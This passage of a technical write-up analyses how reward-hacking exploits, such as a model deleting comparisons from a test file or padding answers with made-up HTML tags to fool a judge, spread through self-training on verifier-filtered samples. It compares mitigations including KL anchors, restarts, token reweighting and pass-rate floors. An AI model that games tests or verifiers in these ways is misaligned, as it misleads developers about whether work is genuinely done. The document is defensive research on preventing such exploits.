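With equal amounts of generated and trusted data, the exploit disappears on prompts where honest attempts pass more than half the time. Where they pass 10% of the time, it settles at 44% of attempts, and where they pass 1% of the time, at 49%. Training on the trusted solutions should also raise the honest pass rate, which would lower these figures. But the exploit's starting rate doesn't affect the final result, so rarity gives no lasting protection once sampling has found the exploit. Original data that cover only other prompts don't count in this calculation.

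Other guarantees are about maximizing the verifier's score. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated rounds of generating, filtering and training can reach the highest possible reward if the number of retained samples grows each round. With a constant number, random noise can keep the model below that level. On prompt B, the model gets the highest possible reward by exploiting the verifier every time, so a more efficient schedule leads to constant exploitation sooner.

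Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) allow for a biased verifier in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They fit a linear regression to real data once, then repeatedly refit it to generated data that the verifier accepted. Filtering reduces random error at first, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's assumptions, including any that are wrong. A slightly biased verifier therefore improves the model for a while, but then progress stops or reverses.

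Their experiment with handwritten digits fits this account. With a good verifier, an image generator that started with only 500 real images improved greatly over 40 rounds and came fairly close to one trained on 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or got worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same problem in self-training loops, which remove only the errors a verifier can detect.

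In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) examine whether original data can correct a bad filter. In their model, some of the people choosing the samples are malicious. If the malicious choices tend to agree with what genuine users want, mixing in original data keeps the result at least as good as that data. If the two conflict, this guarantee fails, and they conclude that adding original data is not a sufficient defence. A verifier that accepts only exploits on prompt B is an extreme case of such a conflict.

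## Anchoring the model to its starting point

An anchor keeps the model close to the base model during training. Unlike tests, caps and dilution, it can adjust an exploit's influence on training according to how likely the base model was to produce it, so that an exploit the base model almost never produced stays rarer than one it produced often. How well this works depends on whether the developer adds the anchor to reward maximization or to fine-tuning, and on the direction of the KL divergence between the two models.

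### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

KL(new‖base) averages over the new model's answers, so it is large when the new model often gives an answer that the base model hardly ever gives. KL(base‖new) averages over the base model's answers and is large when the new model stops giving answers the base model often gives. The next table gives both divergences after training has raised an exploit to half of all answers.

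| Exploit's base probability | KL(new‖base) | KL(base‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |

KL(new‖base) keeps growing as the exploit gets rarer in the base model, while KL(base‖new) levels off, because beyond a certain point it measures only how much probability ordinary answers lost to the exploit. The names "forward" and "reverse" are used inconsistently for the two directions, so it is safer to give the formula.

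### Maximizing reward with a KL penalty

Suppose a developer trains the model to maximize its average reward minus b × KL(new‖base), where b is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability must equal the same constant, because the probabilities sum to one. This gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/b) / Z,

where π₀ is the base model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof that this optimum is unique: any other model π falls short of it by exactly b × KL(π‖π*).

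With a pass-or-fail verifier, the formula multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by e^(1/b) and leaves the weight of rejected answers unchanged. On prompt A, honest successes outnumber exploits by 500 to 1. Both get the same factor, so the ratio stays 500 to 1 for any value of b.

On prompt B, only the exploit passes, so its odds relative to everything else rise by a factor of e^(1/b). The table gives its probability at the optimum.

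| Penalty strength b | Base probability 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 0.145 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% | 2% |

This anchor preserves probability weighting, since an exploit with a thousandth of another's base odds ends with a thousandth of the other's final odds. But the result is very sensitive to b. An exploit with base probability p makes up more than half of the answers once b falls below 1/ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 0.145 for prompt B. A developer who chose b for accuracy alone could easily set it below that threshold.

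*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for reasoning strategies. When the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. In the paper's experiments, GRPO eventually collapsed both with and without a KL penalty.

### Adding the penalty to fine-tuning

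Filtered-sample training minimizes cross-entropy on a fixed set of retained answers, and this changes the result. Let x be the exploit's new probability on prompt B and λ the strength of the penalty. With one retained exploit and KL(new‖base), the loss is

−log x + λ [x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x [logit(x) − logit(p)] = 1/λ,

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). At strength 1, the solution is about 18% for a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and 48% for 1 in 10. For 1 in a million, it is still about 9%. Rarity helps, but much less than under reward maximization, where a thousandfold difference in base odds survives intact.

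Cross-entropy training heavily penalizes a model for leaving a retained exploit rare, because the loss −log x grows without limit as the exploit's probability x approaches zero. Under reward maximization, a rare exploit adds almost nothing to the average reward, because it can add at most its own probability.

Reversing the penalty to KL(base‖new) removes nearly all of the remaining dependence on rarity. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

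−log x + λ [−p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x)],

which is lowest at

x = (1 + λp)/(1 + λ).

At strength 1, this is 50% for a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and 55% for 1 in 10.

The term in brackets is the average cross-entropy loss on unfiltered samples from the base model, so this anchor is equivalent to mixing λ base-model samples into the data for every retained exploit on that prompt. The result is almost the same as the 1/(1 + h) for h trusted solutions, but nearly all base-model samples on prompt B are failures. Training on them suppresses the exploit by teaching the model to keep failing, whereas trusted solutions would also teach it how to succeed.

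| Strength λ | KL(new‖base), 1 in 1,000 | KL(new‖base), 1 in 10 | KL(base‖new), 1 in 1,000 | KL(base‖new), 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | over 99.9% | 91% | 92% |
| 1 | 18% | 48% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 3% | 17% | 9% | 18% |

For an exploit with a base probability of 1 in 1,000, KL(new‖base) is a better penalty than KL(base‖new) at strengths above about 0.12. At lower strengths, neither has much effect.

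Neither penalty fully restores the weighting on prompt A. If one exploit enters the data with 32 honest successes, plain fine-tuning pushes the exploit's share of the answers towards 3%. At strength 1, the KL(base‖new) penalty lowers this share to 1.6%, and the KL(new‖base) penalty lowers it to 1.0%. Reward maximization with a penalty of 0.1 or 0.2 gives a share of 0.2%.

These figures treat each prompt separately. A developer can also apply the penalty on prompts that yielded no accepted answers, where no cross-entropy loss opposes it. Doing so should slow the spread of an exploit from one prompt to others, although none of the experiments here measured this effect.

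### Penalties coded in the wrong direction

Developers who use reinforcement learning may be using a different anchor from the one they intended. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a correct estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. Training code often estimates KL(new‖base) from sampled answers and then differentiates the estimate, which ignores that changing the model also changes which answers it samples.

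The simplest estimate is the log-ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Its gradient averages to zero, so including it in the loss adds noise without anchoring the model. GRPO normally uses a less noisy estimate, often called K3, whose average gradient is that of KL(base‖new). *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that nearly every GRPO implementation still had this problem.

Reward maximization with KL(base‖new) has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

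π(y) = b π₀(y) / (c − R(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. On prompt B with b = 0.2, the exploit reaches 80%, compared with 13% under the intended penalty. If the base probability were 1 in 10, it would reach 82%. The mistake therefore removes most of the protection that rarity gives on prompts like B. On prompt A, the odds between exploits and honest successes still don't change, because both have the same reward.

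This calculation treats a whole answer as a single choice. Language models generate answers token by token, and Tang and Munos show that the usual token-level loss doesn't follow the gradient of any divergence between whole answers. GRPO also rescales rewards, which changes the effective strength of the penalty. The exact percentages therefore won't carry over to a real run. A developer who relies on the penalty to keep rare exploits rare should check how the code implements it.

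*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four ways of coding the penalty on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. Adding the log-ratio to the loss made training unstable, and subtracting K3 from the reward made it collapse. Adding K3 to the loss, as GRPO usually does, kept training stable despite a biased gradient. Configurations with the correct gradient also performed better on the training task and on other subjects.

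Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, prefer to keep the penalty in the loss and correct its gradient. A penalty on the whole answer penalizes each token for every later departure from the base model, which they found unhelpful in long reasoning. Both fixes avoid the accidental reversal.

This problem is easier to avoid in fine-tuning. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the developer can calculate either divergence exactly at each position in a retained answer. If the exploit depends on one decisive token, such as the one that opens the test file, the two-outcome calculations apply fairly directly to that token.

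### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested an anchor in ordinary fine-tuning. They found that models trained with dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's loss by its probability, could drift far from the base model, especially on medical questions. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty of λ × KL(base‖new) to stop this.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an old model, on medical exam questions and tested it on three medical benchmarks.

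| Method | Average accuracy, 10,000 examples | Average accuracy, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% |

ASFT, which combines dynamic fine-tuning with the penalty, did much better than either part alone. When added to ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty cancelled nearly everything the model had learned. In mathematics, however, with 10,000 examples and Qwen2.5-7B, adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the result (16.8% compared with 16.7%). ASFT reached 28.8%, about a point above dynamic fine-tuning.

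The experiment provides little evidence about exploits, because it used existing datasets rather than the model's own filtered answers and did not measure cheating. The main runs also used a penalty strength of only 0.05. If a developer added that penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, a retained exploit on prompt B would still settle at about 95%. A strength that improves accuracy may therefore be far too weak to suppress an exploit.

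In medicine, Zhu and colleagues got higher accuracy with KL(base‖new) than with KL(new‖base), perhaps because it preserves the full range of the base model's answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where KL(base‖new) seemed to leave the model's answers too random. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to choose between the two directions. For rare exploits, the calculations support using KL(new‖base) at a reasonable strength.

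The extra memory and training time are manageable. Keeping the base model in memory raised ASFT's memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, and training took 24% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. A version using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, needed only 41 gigabytes because switching off the added weights recovers the base model without a second copy. The LoRA version's medical accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 42.0% for full ASFT.

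### Restarting from the base model each round

Restarting from the base model each round is a simpler anchor, with no penalty to tune. In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues sample from the latest model but fine-tune the base model on those samples. An earlier method, ReST, continues from the previous round's weights instead.

Singh and colleagues compared the two on programming problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. The two models did about equally well on new problems from the training collection, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate benchmark. Models trained with restarts also showed no major losses on a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. Restarting therefore seems to protect abilities that the training data don't cover, though Singh and colleagues did not examine exploits.

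An exploit can still compound, because the samples carry it from one round to the next. In the running example of 1,000 prompts like B, the 62 exploits from the first round could lead to about 474 in the second. Restoring the original weights removes the effect of training on the first 62, but this is the smaller part of the problem, because the developer then trains the restored weights on all 474.

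Sampling from the base model every round would prevent this, because its exploit rate never rises. Three rounds' worth of samples, or 192 per prompt, would yield exploits for about 175 prompts. But the developer would lose the better samples that an improved model produces. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L once on three times as many mathematics solutions from the base model, it scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Giving up 1.6 points may be reasonable on tasks with a weak verifier.

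Restarts work well with a KL penalty if the developer always measures the penalty from the original base model. With KL(new‖base) at strength 1, the probability of a retained exploit on prompt B settles at 18% in every round. If the developer instead measures the penalty from the previous round's model, and each round retains only the exploit, its probability rises from 18% to 57% and then 82%.

### Anchors that move, and smaller updates

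Some reinforcement learning methods deliberately move the anchor by periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies these reference resets. It shows that training to the optimum i times with penalty strength b, resetting the reference after each period, gives the same optimum as training once with strength b/i. For prompt B, two periods at b = 0.2 are equivalent to one at b = 0.1, so the exploit goes from 13% after the first period to 96% after the second.

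Resets can still improve a model. On a summarization task, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and a weaker fixed penalty did not perform as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to how resets change the path of training. But a developer who uses resets gives up the lasting protection of a fixed anchor.

Zhang and Ba's anchor moves continuously, as a running average of the model's past weights. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this anchor scored 53.9% on olympiad mathematics, compared with 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. In their equations, a steady push in one direction eventually leaves the anchor a fixed distance behind the model while both keep moving, so the anchor slows an exploit's growth but does not set a limit on it.

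Developers can also average the final weights with the base model's weights. If the exploit's logit changed in proportion to the weights, an equal average would put the logit halfway between its old and new values. An exploit raised by fine-tuning from 0.1% to 99% would fall to about 24%, and one raised from 10% to 99% would fall to 77%. This relationship holds only roughly in real networks, so the developer would need to measure the result.

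Smaller updates, through a lower learning rate or fewer passes, have a similar effect. In the two-outcome model, two units of cross-entropy training raise an exploit's probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 10% to 35%. Early in training, the odds of any rare exploit grow by about the same factor, so an exploit that starts out rarer stays rarer. However, all retained exploits train the same parameters, so a trick that appears in 62 examples may receive a large total update even if the update from each example is small.

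### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail when the verifier's score has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true usefulness and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful.

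For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. Raising that rate to once in 1,000 answers adds at least 10 to the average score but only about 0.01 to KL(new‖base). A larger threshold gives the same gain for a smaller divergence. The extra score comes from a few vastly overrated answers, while almost all the others remain ordinary.

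Filtering on the score has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only answers that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the score's errors are independent of true usefulness and have much heavier tails, the average usefulness of the kept answers falls back to that of unfiltered answers. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. A developer who keeps only the very highest scores from a process reward model is relying on the second case.

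Researchers looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for inputs that one of the models overrated. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 to the KL divergence but only two or three hundredths of a point to the average reward. Errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of usefulness, though, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

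A bounded reward prevents this failure, and a pass-or-fail verifier never gives more than 1. But the exploit on prompt B gets the same 1 as an honest success would, so the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh that reward.

### Penalizing steep gradients instead

The main proposal of Ackermann and colleagues, gradient regularization, steers training towards flatter regions of the reward without holding the model near the base model. They argue that reward hacking often relies on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the answer would lose most of the score. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient.

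Estimating this penalty involves computing the policy gradient, taking a small trial step along it, then computing the gradient again and comparing the two. In one setup, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school mathematics. The reward came either from fixed rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that was given the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on new problems.

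| Reward and model | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its ability. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and gradient regularization worked even better. The results are encouraging, but the models are small, the larger one had only one run per condition, and the judge was weak.

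Deleting a comparison from a test is a different kind of exploit because it works however the model words the edit, so it probably isn't a narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat but wrong region, though they did not see this happen.

The two-outcome model suggests that the method would help when an exploit starts out rare. In this model, the gradient of the average reward is x(1 − x), which is close to zero when the exploit is very rare or nearly universal. With an illustrative penalty strength of 10, an exploit that starts at 0.1% stalls at about 6%, while one that starts above about 40% still rises towards 100%. The penalty would also stop a rare honest solution in the same way.

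The method shouldn't be applied directly to filtered-sample training. For cross-entropy on a retained exploit, the gradient has size 1 − x, where x is the exploit's probability, so it is largest when the exploit is rare and zero once the model always uses it. In the two-outcome model, penalizing that gradient would therefore make the model learn the exploit faster.

### What an anchor costs

A KL penalty of any given strength limits rare honest solutions as much as equally rare exploits. If the model solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and has no exploit for it, a penalty with b = 0.2 limits the honest solution to the same 13% of attempts as an equally rare exploit. Lowering b to 0.1 would raise the limit to 96% for both. A developer can, however, use a weaker penalty on tasks where the verifier is trustworthy.

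In the table of mathematics results, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when the reward came from reliable rules. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, raising the penalty to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% when each wrong answer passed on only one prompt. Some developers of recent models have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while others keep it for stability.

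The opposite problem arises when the base model already cheats. Suppose it exploits a prompt in half of its attempts and solves it honestly once in 1,000. A KL penalty on reward maximization also preserves this 500-to-1 ratio of exploits to honest solutions. At b = 0.2, the optimal policy exploits the prompt 99% of the time and solves it honestly 0.2% of the time. Without the penalty, negative updates from other prompts might suppress the exploit, as they suppressed narrowly accepted errors in Li and colleagues' experiment.

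The choice of base model therefore matters as much as the strength of the penalty. Some current agents cheat in more than half of their runs on ordinary tasks, and anchoring such a model to itself would help preserve the cheating. Before using an anchor, a developer should measure how often the base model exploits the training prompts. If exploits are already common, the developer should repair the verifier or choose an earlier checkpoint.

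## Weighting or dropping successes by how often they were sampled

An anchor guards against rare exploits indirectly, by keeping the new model close to the base model. A developer can also target rare successes directly, by giving unlikely answers less weight in the loss or by leaving out prompts that the model seldom passes. Both methods work well while an exploit is rare, but they also suppress equally rare honest solutions, and they stop working once the exploit is common.

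### Dynamic fine-tuning

Dynamic fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues designed to cancel the 1/probability factor in ordinary fine-tuning, weights each token's loss by the token's current probability:

loss = −Σ sg[π(yₜ)] log π(yₜ)

Here π(yₜ) is the probability of the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The "stop gradient" operator sg means the weight is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Because π ∇ log π equals ∇π, the method follows the gradient of the token's probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient of its logarithm.

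In the two-outcome model, dynamic fine-tuning on a retained exploit raises the exploit's logit at the same rate as the policy gradient, x(1 − x), where x is the exploit's current probability. The exploit therefore needs about 1,013 units of training to go from 0.1% to 50%, compared with 8 under standard fine-tuning.

The method also improves accuracy when a model is trained on its own filtered samples. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 mathematics questions four times each and kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. In the PPO and GRPO runs, the model generated its answers during training.

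| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.9% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 24.0% |
| PPO | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 32.0% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 35.4% |

These are big gains for a one-line change, though they come from one small model. The test answers were also sampled without sharpening, which favours a method that concentrates probability on the model's preferred tokens. None of the experiments counted exploits, so only the calculation supports using dynamic fine-tuning as a safeguard.

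The main drawback of dynamic fine-tuning is that the model learns little from text to which it assigns low probability. On a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues also expect it to do poorly on hard examples, for the same reason.

### How an exploit can still take hold

Dynamic fine-tuning gives an exploit more weight as the model learns it, so it delays lock-in but does not rule it out. As with a policy gradient, most of the delay disappears if an earlier round of training has already raised the exploit's rate to 1%.

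Repeated exploits also shorten the delay. If each of the 62 exploits from the 1,000 prompts like B equally reinforced the decision to open the test file, the delay could shrink by a factor of 62, to about 16 units per exploit. That is still far longer than under ordinary fine-tuning, where the same effect would reduce the delay from 8 units to about an eighth of a unit.

The more serious weakness is that the method treats each token separately, so it holds back an exploit only if the exploit contains very unlikely tokens. The next table compares three exploits that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts. They differ in how many tokens make the exploit rare, and every other token has probability 1. The last two columns give the training needed to raise the probability of the whole exploit to 50%, assuming each token's logit changes independently.

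| Unlikely tokens | Probability of each | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8 units | 1,013 units |
| 2 | 3.2% | 7 units | 41 units |
| 10 | 50% | 16 units | 19 units |

An exploit is fully delayed if it depends on one very unlikely decision, but barely delayed if the model reaches it through ten choices that each had about a 50% chance, because no single token is unusual. An agent that gradually moves toward editing a test, after reading it for good reasons and trying several other repairs, may be closer to the second case.

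Dynamic fine-tuning also gives likely tokens nearly their full weight. Once the model has opened the test file, the tokens that delete the comparison may each have a probability of 90%, so they are trained at 90% of full weight. The model could get better at carrying out the exploit while remaining unlikely to start it.

Weighting the whole answer by its probability would avoid the problem of rarity being split across tokens, but it hardly trains the model. When Wu and colleagues tried it, average accuracy went from 15.9% to 15.8%, compared with 31.6% for token-level weights on the same data. This is because the weights are far too small. For example, even an honest solution of 300 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a total probability of about one in 50 trillion. A developer would need the combined probability of all the ways to carry out an exploit, and no token-level formula gives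 that.

### Later versions and a reassessment

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, weight a token by its probability π only if π is below a threshold τ, and give all other tokens weight 1. This is meant to limit the influence of surprising tokens without slowing learning from the rest. Accuracy was best with τ around 0.7. Lower thresholds made training unstable, and higher ones down-weighted too many useful tokens.

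This gives the same protection as dynamic fine-tuning against a single very unlikely token, because a token with a probability of 0.1% is far below any sensible threshold. The choice of τ matters more for exploits made of moderately unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 50% gets half weight when τ is 0.7, but full weight when τ is 0.3.

*GFT* also changes what the model learns from. For each question, it combines one expert solution, three solutions from a larger model and four of the model's own attempts. It scores all eight against the group average, so wrong answers push the model away. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the two changes had separate benefits:

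| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.7% |
| Thresholded weights only | 63.9% |
| Group comparison only | 66.0% |
| Both | 70.5% |

Dynamic fine-tuning scored 64.4% on the same benchmark. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 41.5%, while the full *GFT* method raised it to 49.6%. The result for thresholded weights is the relevant one for a filtered pipeline, because the group comparison needs trusted solutions and rejected answers. Gan and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

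Li, He and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They point out that a low-probability token can be useful new information or noise, and that its probability alone isn't enough to tell which. They also show that all these weights are zero or positive, so they can reduce or increase a training example's influence but can't make the model less likely to repeat it. A developer who suspects an exploit can therefore use reweighting to slow the model's learning of it, but not to make the model unlearn it.

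In their experiments, the value of reweighting depended heavily on the task. Dynamic fine-tuning was the best of the existing methods on mathematics for all three models tested, but its results on programming were mixed. Qwen3-4B averaged 39.7% on programming before training, 45.7% after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, and 40.0% after dynamic fine-tuning, which lost nearly all of the improvement. This is a problem because developers most need protection from exploits in programming.

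Li and colleagues propose an alternative in which they complete ordinary fine-tuning, freeze the result, and then add small gates that can weaken, strengthen or reverse what each part of the model learned. They train the gates only to make the model's predictions more certain. The method raised average accuracy on both mathematics and programming, but the main results use whichever of 42 gate settings scored best on the test benchmarks, so they are probably too favourable.

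It also looks unsuitable as a protection against exploits. In their simplified analysis, greater certainty helps if the model already favours the correct answer and hurts if it favours a wrong one. Greater certainty would therefore push a model that has come to prefer an exploit further towards it.

### Requiring a minimum pass rate

Dropping prompts with too few successes is simpler and, against rare exploits, much stronger. Suppose a developer draws 64 answers per prompt and uses a prompt only if the verifier accepts at least 4 of them. If the model's only way to pass is an exploit that it produces with probability p, the chance of reaching 4 is

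1 − Σ C(64, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(64−j), summed over j from 0 to 3.

For p = 0.001, this is about 6 in 10 million, compared with a 6% chance of at least one success. The next table gives the share of prompts kept under different floors. The figures are the same whether or not the successes are honest.

| Accepted answers required | Success rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | 99.9% |
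| 2 of 64 | 0.2% | 13% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 of 64 | 0.00006% | 0.4% | 40% | 89% |

A floor of 4 almost certainly removes all 62 exploits that the 1,000 prompts like B would otherwise yield. It keeps 89% of the prompts that the model solves honestly 10% of the time, but drops 99.6% of those it solves honestly 1% of the time, which are the prompts the model could learn the most from.

A floor on the number of successes also removes rare honest solutions. Suppose the model solves each of 1,000 prompts honestly 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong answers. If the developer keeps one accepted answer per prompt, the data will contain about 461 honest solutions and 46 false ones. A floor of 4 removes nearly all of both. Losing ten honest solutions to exclude one false one may be sensible for software tasks with tests the model can edit, but it would be wasteful for most mathematics.

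The floor also has some gaps:

- It counts every accepted answer to a prompt together. On prompt A, the 32 honest successes easily meet it, so an occasional exploit still gets in.
- It has to be a share of the samples and not a fixed number. If the developer draws 640 answers and still asks for only 4 successes, a once-in-1,000 exploit meets the floor 0.4% of the time, about 7,000 times as often as with 64 draws.
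- Like sorting by pass rate for an audit, it fails in later rounds once the exploit has spread.

Measuring pass rates with the base model partly closes the last gap here too. But the model would then never train on prompts it learned to solve during training, which defeats much of the purpose of repeating the rounds.

### Drawing fewer samples

Sampling fewer answers per prompt also keeps out rare successes, and it saves money. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that sampling many answers mostly adds bad data. The paper studies iterative DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to train a model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. Developers commonly draw 8 or 16 answers to find each pair.

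To test the argument, they had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems up to eight times each and used a verifier that compared final answers. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. In the two harder groups, all earlier attempts had been rejected. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each.

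| Attempts needed | False according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, though the step from 28% to 35% could be. Only one person checked each answer, but both models' checks showed the same trend. The models missed at least half of the false positives that people found, which is another reason to be careful about using such models as auditors. The false positives are mostly lucky guesses and faulty reasoning, and even the easiest group had many.

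The first of two propositions in the paper explains the trend. If a prompt yields its first accepted answer only on the N-th attempt, the expected chance that this answer is false rises with N. The proof has three steps:

1. Let α be the model's true success rate on the prompt, with every value equally likely beforehand. The verifier accepts all correct answers and a share ε of wrong ones.
2. Each additional rejection makes a low α more likely.
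3. The false share of accepted answers gets larger as α gets smaller, as in the earlier formula for stricter tests, so its expected value rises with N.

For example, if ε is 1% and the pass rate is estimated from one success in N attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is false is about 1% for N = 2, 15% for N = 16 and 64% for N = 64. The proof assumes that ε is the same for every prompt, which is unrealistic because wrong answers pass some tests much more easily than others. Still, the general trend that rarer successes are more likely to be false seems right.

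The second proposition holds even for a perfect verifier. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1/N to some target η requires a KL divergence from the old model of at least roughly η log N − H(η), where H(η) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability η. Going from one success in 16 to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.73. Learning from rare successes requires this much change whether they are discoveries or exploits.

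Rao and colleagues found that the drift increased from 0.0031 with 2 samples per prompt to 0.0071 with 16. The 16-sample run also produced three times as many training pairs, so some of the extra drift may come from more training.

### Correcting failures instead of searching for successes

Their alternative method, PACE, draws only two answers per prompt:

1. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the two form a training pair. If both are right, PACE skips the prompt.
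2. If both are wrong, the model sees a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and writes a corrected solution.
3. PACE removes the final answer from the correction and has the model finish it from the reasoning alone. It keeps the correction only if the model arrives at the right result.
4. The correction and a failed attempt form a pair for DPO.

The second step resembles the hints in *STaR*, and the third is meant to catch reasoning that merely leads up to a known answer. The method got about the same accuracy as 16 samples per prompt for about a fifth of the time:

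| Model | 2 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 57.6% |

When every run used 5,000 pairs, the sampling budget barely affected accuracy, which was 21.3% with 2 samples and 21.4% with 16. PACE reached 21.9%. Large budgets may admit more false positives without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

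The experiment with corrupted labels more closely resembles a shared exploit. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so a wrong answer of "0" passed on those problems. They measured how often sampling found an answer that matched a corrupted label, and tracked accuracy over four rounds.

| Method | Matched a corrupted label | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
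| 2 samples | 4.3% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| 16 samples | 28.1% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

A smaller budget kept out most of the false positives, but the run with 2 samples ended with by far the worst accuracy. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the corrupted labels reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and the same method did well on clean labels. The result is a reason not to judge a safeguard only by the number of false positives.

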